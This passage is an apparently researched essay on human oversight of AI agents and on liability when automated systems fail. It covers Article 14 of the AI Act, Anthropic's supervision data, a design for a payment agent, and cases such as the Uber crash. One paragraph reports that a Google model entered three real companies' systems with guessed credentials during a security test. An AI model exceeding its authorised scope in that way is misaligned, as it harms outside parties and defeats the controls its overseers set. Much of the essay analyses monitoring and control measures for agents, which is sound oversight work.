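Like some actions of a software agent, a driverless car's braking happens too fast for a person to correct and can't be undone. But the car has a small set of possible actions, which an assessor can test thoroughly, while an agent with a web browser and a company credit card has far too many to test one by one.

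### Setting limits before the agent acts

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, accept much of this diagnosis. If a person approves every action, the agent is no longer autonomous, and if she looks only at overall results, she may notice harm too late. They therefore apply anticipatory oversight, in Baum and Laux's sense, to agents. Before the agent starts, the person responsible sets out four things:

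- the purposes of the task, and which has priority if they conflict
- the actions, tools, data and contacts that the agent may and may not use
- the considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case
- the conditions under which it must hand a decision to a person.

The person later inspects what the agent did and revises its instructions. In one example, an agent manages the correspondence of a professor who leads a research group. Each meeting it declines clashes with something else, so no single refusal looks wrong, but over a week most of the declined meetings are with students who need supervision. The professor discovers the problem only by reading the week's decisions together, and can then give students a higher priority.

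Written limits are useful only if something enforces them. Baum and colleagues list three ways to enforce them: training the model to follow them, building restrictions into the agent, and restricting the systems around it. For riskier actions, IMDA prefers access controls to instructions in the agent's prompt, since an agent may "forget" an instruction. A case from September 2026 supports this preference. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Google model entered the systems of three real companies during a security test, using guessed credentials that it had treated as within the test's scope. A network connection that reached only the test machines would have prevented this, regardless of how the model understood its task.

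### Whether advance limits satisfy Article 14

Baum and colleagues treat setting limits, running the agent and inspecting the results as a repeating cycle within the period of use that Article 14(1) covers. This is a reasonable reading, since a manager who revises an agent's limits every Friday is overseeing it during its use, even if she never watches it work.

Advance limits alone would not satisfy the rest of the article, because someone has to be able to override or stop the agent while it is running. Baum and colleagues meet this requirement with automatic tripwires and handovers to a person, and present advance limits as an addition to intervention during use. In practice, someone has to be on call whenever the agent is running, with a working way to stop it.

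Handover conditions also depend on foresight, so they face the same objection as an automatic shutdown. IMDA's partial answer is to refuse by default any new kind of action that has no approval policy, and any action that needs approval when the approver is unreachable. The company then needs to list only what the agent may do, not everything that could go wrong.

Refusal by default cannot catch a harmful pattern of permitted actions, such as the declined student meetings. Only inspection is likely to reveal such a pattern, so people have to inspect often enough that any harm between inspections stays small or reversible. Weekly inspection would be too infrequent to satisfy Article 14 for an agent that could do serious, irreversible harm through permitted actions within an hour.

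Another gap, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, is that the Act does not clearly oblige deployers to carry out complex oversight measures that the provider has specified. This seems too pessimistic, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, and Baum and colleagues think this duty could cover setting an agent's limits. A provider can remove much of the doubt by writing the measures into the instructions as requirements. Baum and colleagues also consider it an open question whether a deployer that sets its own limits could become the provider, so the original provider should describe the range of permitted settings in the original documentation.

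They acknowledge that documented limits and regular inspections can become "oversight theatre", which satisfies a regulator without changing what the agent does. They also think current agents probably do not meet their conditions, and that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until the agents do. That is sound advice for an agent with broad access and an open-ended task, but an agent with a short list of permitted actions is much easier to control.

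### How people supervise agents in practice

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic and mainly concern its own product, Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent work without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 per cent of the agent's turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

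Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but not every interruption is oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 per cent were made to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had enough help.

Anthropic examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73 per cent appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude itself made these estimates, assessing each action in isolation, so they cannot show harm that builds up over several steps. Almost half the actions were in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version of their work. The share of irreversible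 actions may well be higher in finance or customer service.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment on whether people catch dangerous actions. In it, 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected the agent's commands during a coding task. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected. Testers rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5 per cent of those shown after 50 or more requests.

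An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. People caught six of the 116 it missed, so adding human review of every command would have raised the total only to 943.

These are Anthropic's results about its own product, and they supported a decision it wanted to make. From August 2026 it made the automatic check the default for many users, in place of manual approval. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a live customer database. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the check blocked. But the gap between the two detection rates is very large, and the decline over a session matches what psychologists have long found about rare targets. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

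In ordinary use, people approved 97 per cent of requests for individual actions but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they have spotted a danger. Still, the difference suggests that people think harder about a few large decisions than about hundreds of small ones, which supports having them set limits and review plans.

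### An agent that pays suppliers

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle about 2,000 supplier invoices a month, worth roughly €30,000 each working day. The agent compares each invoice with the purchase order and delivery record, then arranges payment. Nannini and colleagues include this kind of agent in their survey of uses. It could become high-risk if the company also used it to judge people's creditworthiness, but it normally is not, so Article 14 would not apply. The article's list is still a useful test of the design.

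The agent can read one mailbox, look up orders and deliveries, and schedule payments to approved suppliers. It cannot add a supplier, change bank details or raise its own limits. The accounting system and the bank enforce these restrictions, so they hold even if the agent misunderstands its instructions.

The agent may pay up to €5,000 per invoice and €40,000 a day, and larger invoices go to a person. The daily limit matters more than the limit per invoice. If the agent can process an invoice every ten seconds, or 360 an hour, a fault could cause it to pay out €1.8 million in an hour without exceeding the limit per invoice. The daily limit renews only after a clerk has looked through the previous day's payments. If it renewed automatically, a fault that began on a Friday evening could use up four days' limits by Monday morning.

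New suppliers and changed bank details always need approval. The approver calls the supplier on the number in the contract, not the one on the invoice. She gets only about five such requests a week, so she is less likely to approve them out of habit than someone who gets fifty a day.

IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions for which companies should consider requiring human approval, but it also describes arrangements in which a person approves only payments above a set amount. Such a threshold suits routine invoices, because a regular supplier that is overpaid will usually deduct the excess from the next bill, whereas money sent to a stranger may be impossible to recover.

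Each payment waits 24 hours before it leaves the account, and anyone in the finance team can cancel it during that time. Once it has left, the company has to ask the bank or the supplier to return the money, and either may refuse. The stop control withdraws the agent's access to the bank and the accounting system and freezes all waiting payments. This is fairly safe for a few days, as long as staff can pay urgent bills by hand.

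| What people must be able to do | In advance | During use | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the agent | Test it on old invoices with known errors | Respond to alerts about unusual totals or refusals | Check a random sample and each supplier's payments |
| Resist automation bias | Keep approval requests few | Ring the supplier before approving | Look for approvals that took only seconds |
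| Interpret its output | Define what counts as a match | See the invoice and order side by side | Correct rules that staff misread |
| Override or reverse a decision | Set the 24-hour delay | Cancel a waiting payment | Recover money already paid |
| Stop the agent | Give staff on duty the power to stop it | Withdraw access and freeze payments | Find the cause before restarting |
| Reconstruct what happened | Decide what to record | Log each action, rule, approval and software version | Keep the log where the agent cannot alter it |

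The retrospective checks can catch problems that the other controls miss, but they are easy to neglect because those controls seem to cover everything. For example, the agent might pay large suppliers early to earn discounts and leave small firms until the last permitted day. Every payment would be within the limits, so the company would find out only by comparing suppliers over a month or when a small firm complained. When the underlying model changes, the company should also repeat the test on old invoices and require approval for every payment until the new version has worked well for a week or two.

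A payroll agent in IMDA's guidance has similar controls. Before each monthly run, the human resources director of the data company Terminal 3 issues a digital authorisation that sets which records the agent may use and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits and records every step, including blocked actions. The agent receives reference codes instead of salaries and bank details. This is the company's own account and includes no error figures, but an authorisation that expires after each run is a good idea for invoices too.

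### Official guidance and certificates

The Commission has published little that would help someone design such controls. Its web page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* mainly explains how agents fit existing definitions, and Nannini and colleagues note that the Commission calls its considerations on agents there "only preliminary". The EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents when they wrote in April 2026. The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models calls for makers of the most capable models to assess the risk of losing control of them, but Gardhouse and colleagues found that it does not discuss specific measures such as emergency stops. Soares reports that the EU considers its rules sufficient for increasingly capable models, while legal experts question how far its powers extend.

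Singapore's guidance, which IMDA updated in May 2026, is much more practical. It advises companies to judge an agent by how much damage an error could do, whether people could reverse it, how much freedom the agent has and how complex its task is. They should then restrict the agent's access, decide which actions need approval, introduce it gradually and monitor how often and how quickly people approve its requests. One example is Dayos, a software company that sorts its internal IT requests into three groups. An agent handles the simplest 60 per cent, such as password resets, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. The agent proposes solutions for another 30 per cent, which an engineer must approve, and does not touch the riskiest 10 per cent, such as security changes.

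Most certificates do not cover the agent itself. Independent auditors can certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but they examine the company's procedures, not whether a particular agent pays the right invoices. Nannini and colleagues stress that this certificate creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. AIUC-1, a private scheme that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, is aimed at agents. It combines an outside audit of the company's controls with technical tests of the agent in areas such as security, safety and reliability. It also creates no presumption of conformity with the Act, and buyers would need to check that the tests covered the tools and permissions they plan to use.

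The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, whatever its capabilities. It describes five levels and proposes "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may operate in a given environment. Such a certificate would suit agents better than one for the model alone. For the invoice agent, it could cover payments to approved suppliers within the daily limit, and would lapse if the company allowed the agent to add suppliers by itself.

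## Assigning responsibility when no one was watching

If a certified product harms somebody while nobody is watching, a court still has to decide who pays and whether anyone committed an offence. Responsibility could fall on the maker, the organisation that used the product, the person on call or the body that certified it.

### What a certificate settles

A certifier checks a product against a list of requirements on one date. A court hearing a compensation claim asks other questions, such as whether the product was as safe as people could expect and whether somebody was careless. A maker can pass every test and then release a bad update, and a hospital can use a certified tool on lesions outside its operating conditions.

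A certificate is useful evidence for the maker, and in the United States it can also block some lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest form of device approval bars most state-law claims about a device's design. IDx-DR reached the market through a less strict process, where this protection is much less certain. In the EU, compliance excuses a maker only if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect.

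| Party | What it controls | Usual ground for liability |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Design, thresholds, instructions and updates | A defect, even if nobody was careless |
| Deploying organisation | Where it uses the product, staffing and local checks | Its own carelessness or that of its staff |
| Person on call | Her own response | Her own carelessness, though her employer normally pays the damages |
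| Certifier | How thoroughly it assesses the product | Rarely liable, mainly if it ignored evidence of a problem |

Certifiers' liability became an issue after the French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to inspect devices or make surprise visits, but must act on evidence that a device may not comply. The court left claims for damages to national law. Germany's highest civil court then rejected a patient's claim, while a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, so patients and buyers can't rely on getting compensation from the certifier.

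### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the idea to a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot had handed control back to the pilots, who mishandled the aircraft. Under the certification rules Elish cites, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The certificate covers the software but not the pilot and software together, so if the handover causes an accident, only the pilot is left to blame. Any product whose safety case assumes a person will respond within a set time has the same weakness, unless someone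 has tested whether people do.

Elish does not think every accident ends this way. In the 1980s a software fault made the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, give patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and by the time the public heard of the accidents, months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. The situation is similar when an autonomous tool misses a cancer, because the error comes to light slowly and the staff have no way to notice it. The remote assistant who gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus is much more exposed to blame, because there was a record of exactly what the assistant said.

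### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Elish wrote about perceived blame, not legal liability, but one of her cases later went to court. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was a supervised test vehicle with an unfinished driving system, not a certified product. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over when necessary.

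NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the backup driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and the NTSB thought this was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Her lawyers said she had been looking at work messages on a company phone while the show played on another, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023).

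The NTSB also found serious failings at Uber. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It recognised that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left, but did not brake hard because Uber had designed it to do so only if that would prevent a crash, and otherwise to rely on the operator. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference.

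About five months earlier, Uber had removed the second operator from its cars, which let it run more cars. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings of operators. Even so, the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, so it had good reason to expect inattention.

The NTSB does not assign fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in claims for damages. In March 2019 a county prosecutor, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no reasons. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors did charge the operator, Vasquez, with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

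At that hearing, a prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. But Uber had removed her colleague, so she also had to record unusual events on a tablet.

Vasquez is only a partial example of a moral crumple zone. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect a backup driver to respond instantly. But Vasquez had more time than that, and if the NTSB is right about the phone, she chose to watch television during it. She deserved some of the blame. Elish's idea fits the rest of the outcome better. Uber gave one person a task that people do badly, removed two safeguards and barely checked on her, yet only she faced criminal charges.

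### The UK's self-driving entity

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* puts more of the responsibility on the company behind the driving system. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle can still drive itself safely and legally. A person in the driver's seat becomes the "user-in-charge" while the system drives. Under section 47, that person commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives, even if it speeds or runs a red light.

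The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls, for example, or deliberate tampering that makes the system work where it shouldn't. The user also loses it once the vehicle has asked her to take over and the time allowed has run out. But the vehicle must still deal safely with her failure to respond, and if it doesn't, she keeps her immunity for any offence that results. This addresses the weakness Elish found in autopilot certification, because a maker cannot meet its obligations just by handing over control.

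If the entity's vehicle breaks a traffic law, the government can restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation, rather than simply prosecuting the entity in the driver's place. The Act's criminal offences for companies mainly concern information. Giving the government false safety information, or withholding what it requires, carries up to five years in prison. The maximum is 14 years if somebody dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident that accurate information would have shown to be a risk.

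Senior managers who consent to such an offence commit it too. The person the company nominated as responsible for the information also commits it, unless she took all reasonable precautions. The company can nominate her only if she agrees, and she would be wise to refuse if she cannot question the engineers, because she would then take the blame for failures she had little power to prevent.

Compensation is handled separately. JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* explains that a 2018 Act places primary civil liability on insurers. An injured person can therefore claim from the vehicle's insurer, which can try to recover the money from the maker.

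In July 2026 much of the 2024 Act still depended on further regulations, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The Act's immunity would not have protected Vasquez in any case, because it applies only in authorised vehicles.

### The EU's new product liability rules

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) into national law. It covers products placed on the market after that date and explicitly includes software, whether it comes inside a machine or over the internet. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Businesses cannot claim under it, so a company that loses money through its invoice agent has to rely on its contract.

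Proving a defect in software is difficult for a patient who has never seen the code. Bauer (2026) notes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that the Directive helps with disclosure duties and rebuttable presumptions. If the claimant has a plausible case, the court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, a product that nobody could effectively oversee might be in breach of such rules.

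If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The maker can rebut either presumption, but will struggle to if it has not kept its logs.

A maker usually escapes liability for a defect that arose after the product left its control. That defence fails if the defect was caused by an update the maker supplied, or by the lack of a safety update it should have supplied.

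### Makers who accept liability

Some makers of autonomous medical AI go further than the law requires. Abramoff's company accepts liability for the performance of IDx-DR when customers use it as intended, and carries medical malpractice insurance. A practice remains responsible if it uses IDx-DR on the wrong patients.

Since 2019, the American Medical Association's policy has been that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and must accept it. This is in tension with the physician oversight policy it adopted in June 2026. If a doctor reviews every output, the product is no longer autonomous, and the maker can argue that the doctor made the diagnosis.

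A promise to pay is worth only as much as the customer can prove and the maker can afford. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, models this for providers who promise that a competent human stands behind an AI's work. If a failure causes a loss *v* and the customer can prove it with probability *θ*, the promised payment *L* has to satisfy

*v*/*θ* ≤ *L* ≤ the smaller of the provider's available capital and the largest sum a court will enforce.

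If a failure costs the customer €200,000 and the customer can prove only half of such failures, the provider would have to promise €400,000 for each proven failure to compensate the customer fully on average. But a court might treat twice the actual loss as an unenforceable penalty. The same arithmetic applies to a maker's promise about its product. Better logs are a simpler solution, because they raise *θ*, the share of failures the customer can prove. A buyer should also check the maker's insurance, since Bauer reports that insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

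### What a nominal reviewer is worth to the maker

Liability rules can give a maker a reason to want a human reviewer who does nothing. Wilson and colleagues point out that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive excluded systems in which a human played a role, so a maker could have benefited from describing a human in the loop without saying what that person did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

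The hospital in the DERM example shows the effect. The tool alone missed about 22 cancers a year, and a second reader who worked properly reduced that to 9. If every missed cancer led to a claim, the maker would have to pay for this many:

| Who is liable after a review | No reviewer | Reviewer who approves everything | Effective reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's employer | 22 | 0 | 0 |
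| The maker | 22 | 22 | 9 |

If review transfers liability to the reviewer, the maker gains as much from a reviewer who approves everything as from a good one, whereas a maker that stays liable benefits only from a reviewer who finds cancers. The Product Liability Directive moves the EU towards keeping the maker liable, because the maker's liability to the patient does not shrink when someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. The maker still has some incentive to accept a poor reviewer, since it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital. It can also argue that a tool whose instructions require a doctor's confirmation was never meant to be safe without it.

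Conversely, if the maker accepts liability only for autonomous use, the hospital has a financial reason to drop a human check that finds 13 cancers a year. It would pay nothing for the tool's 22 misses if it used no reader, but might have to pay for the 9 that a good reader also missed. The contract can avoid this by keeping the maker liable for the tool's errors whether or not a reader checks its results.

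### Three cases

Before signing a contract, the parties can ask, for each serious risk, who would have the knowledge and power to prevent the harm, and then who would be liable for it. The legal answers below are only probable, because national laws differ.

| Case | Who could have prevented it | Who is probably liable |
|---|---|---|
| A skin-cancer tool clears a melanoma from a good photograph | The maker, by setting a more cautious threshold, or the hospital, by keeping a second reader | The maker if the tool was defective or it promised to pay, otherwise perhaps nobody |
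| A driverless shuttle stops on tram tracks and waits four minutes for help, and a tram hits it | The operating company, by having more staff on duty, and the maker, by choosing a safer stopping place | The shuttle's insurer or keeper pays first, then may claim against the operating company or the maker |
| An overnight update makes a tool miss more cancers on one phone model | The maker, by testing that model, and later the hospital, if its monitoring showed a change | The maker, and also the hospital if it ignored the signs |

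In the first case, the patient may have no claim even though two organisations could have prevented the harm. A tool that finds 95 per cent of cancers misses 5 per cent even when it works as described, so one miss does not prove a defect. The nurse who took the photograph could not have recognised the error, so the contract should not name her as the tool's overseer. If she had photographed the sole of a foot, which the tool cannot assess, the hospital would probably be liable.

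The person on call is most at risk of unfair blame in the second case. The log will record that she answered after four minutes, but it may not record that she was helping three other vehicles. The company should therefore also log the length of the queue and when each request reached her screen. If she was asleep, she shares the responsibility and might face prosecution, but if she was busy, the responsibility belongs to whoever decided how many people to have on duty.

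In the third case, responsibility changes with time. On the first morning, only the maker could have known about the fault. If, a week later, the hospital's figures show a sudden rise in clearances and nobody suspends the tool, the hospital has failed in its own duty, and patients cleared after that may have a claim against both the maker and the hospital.
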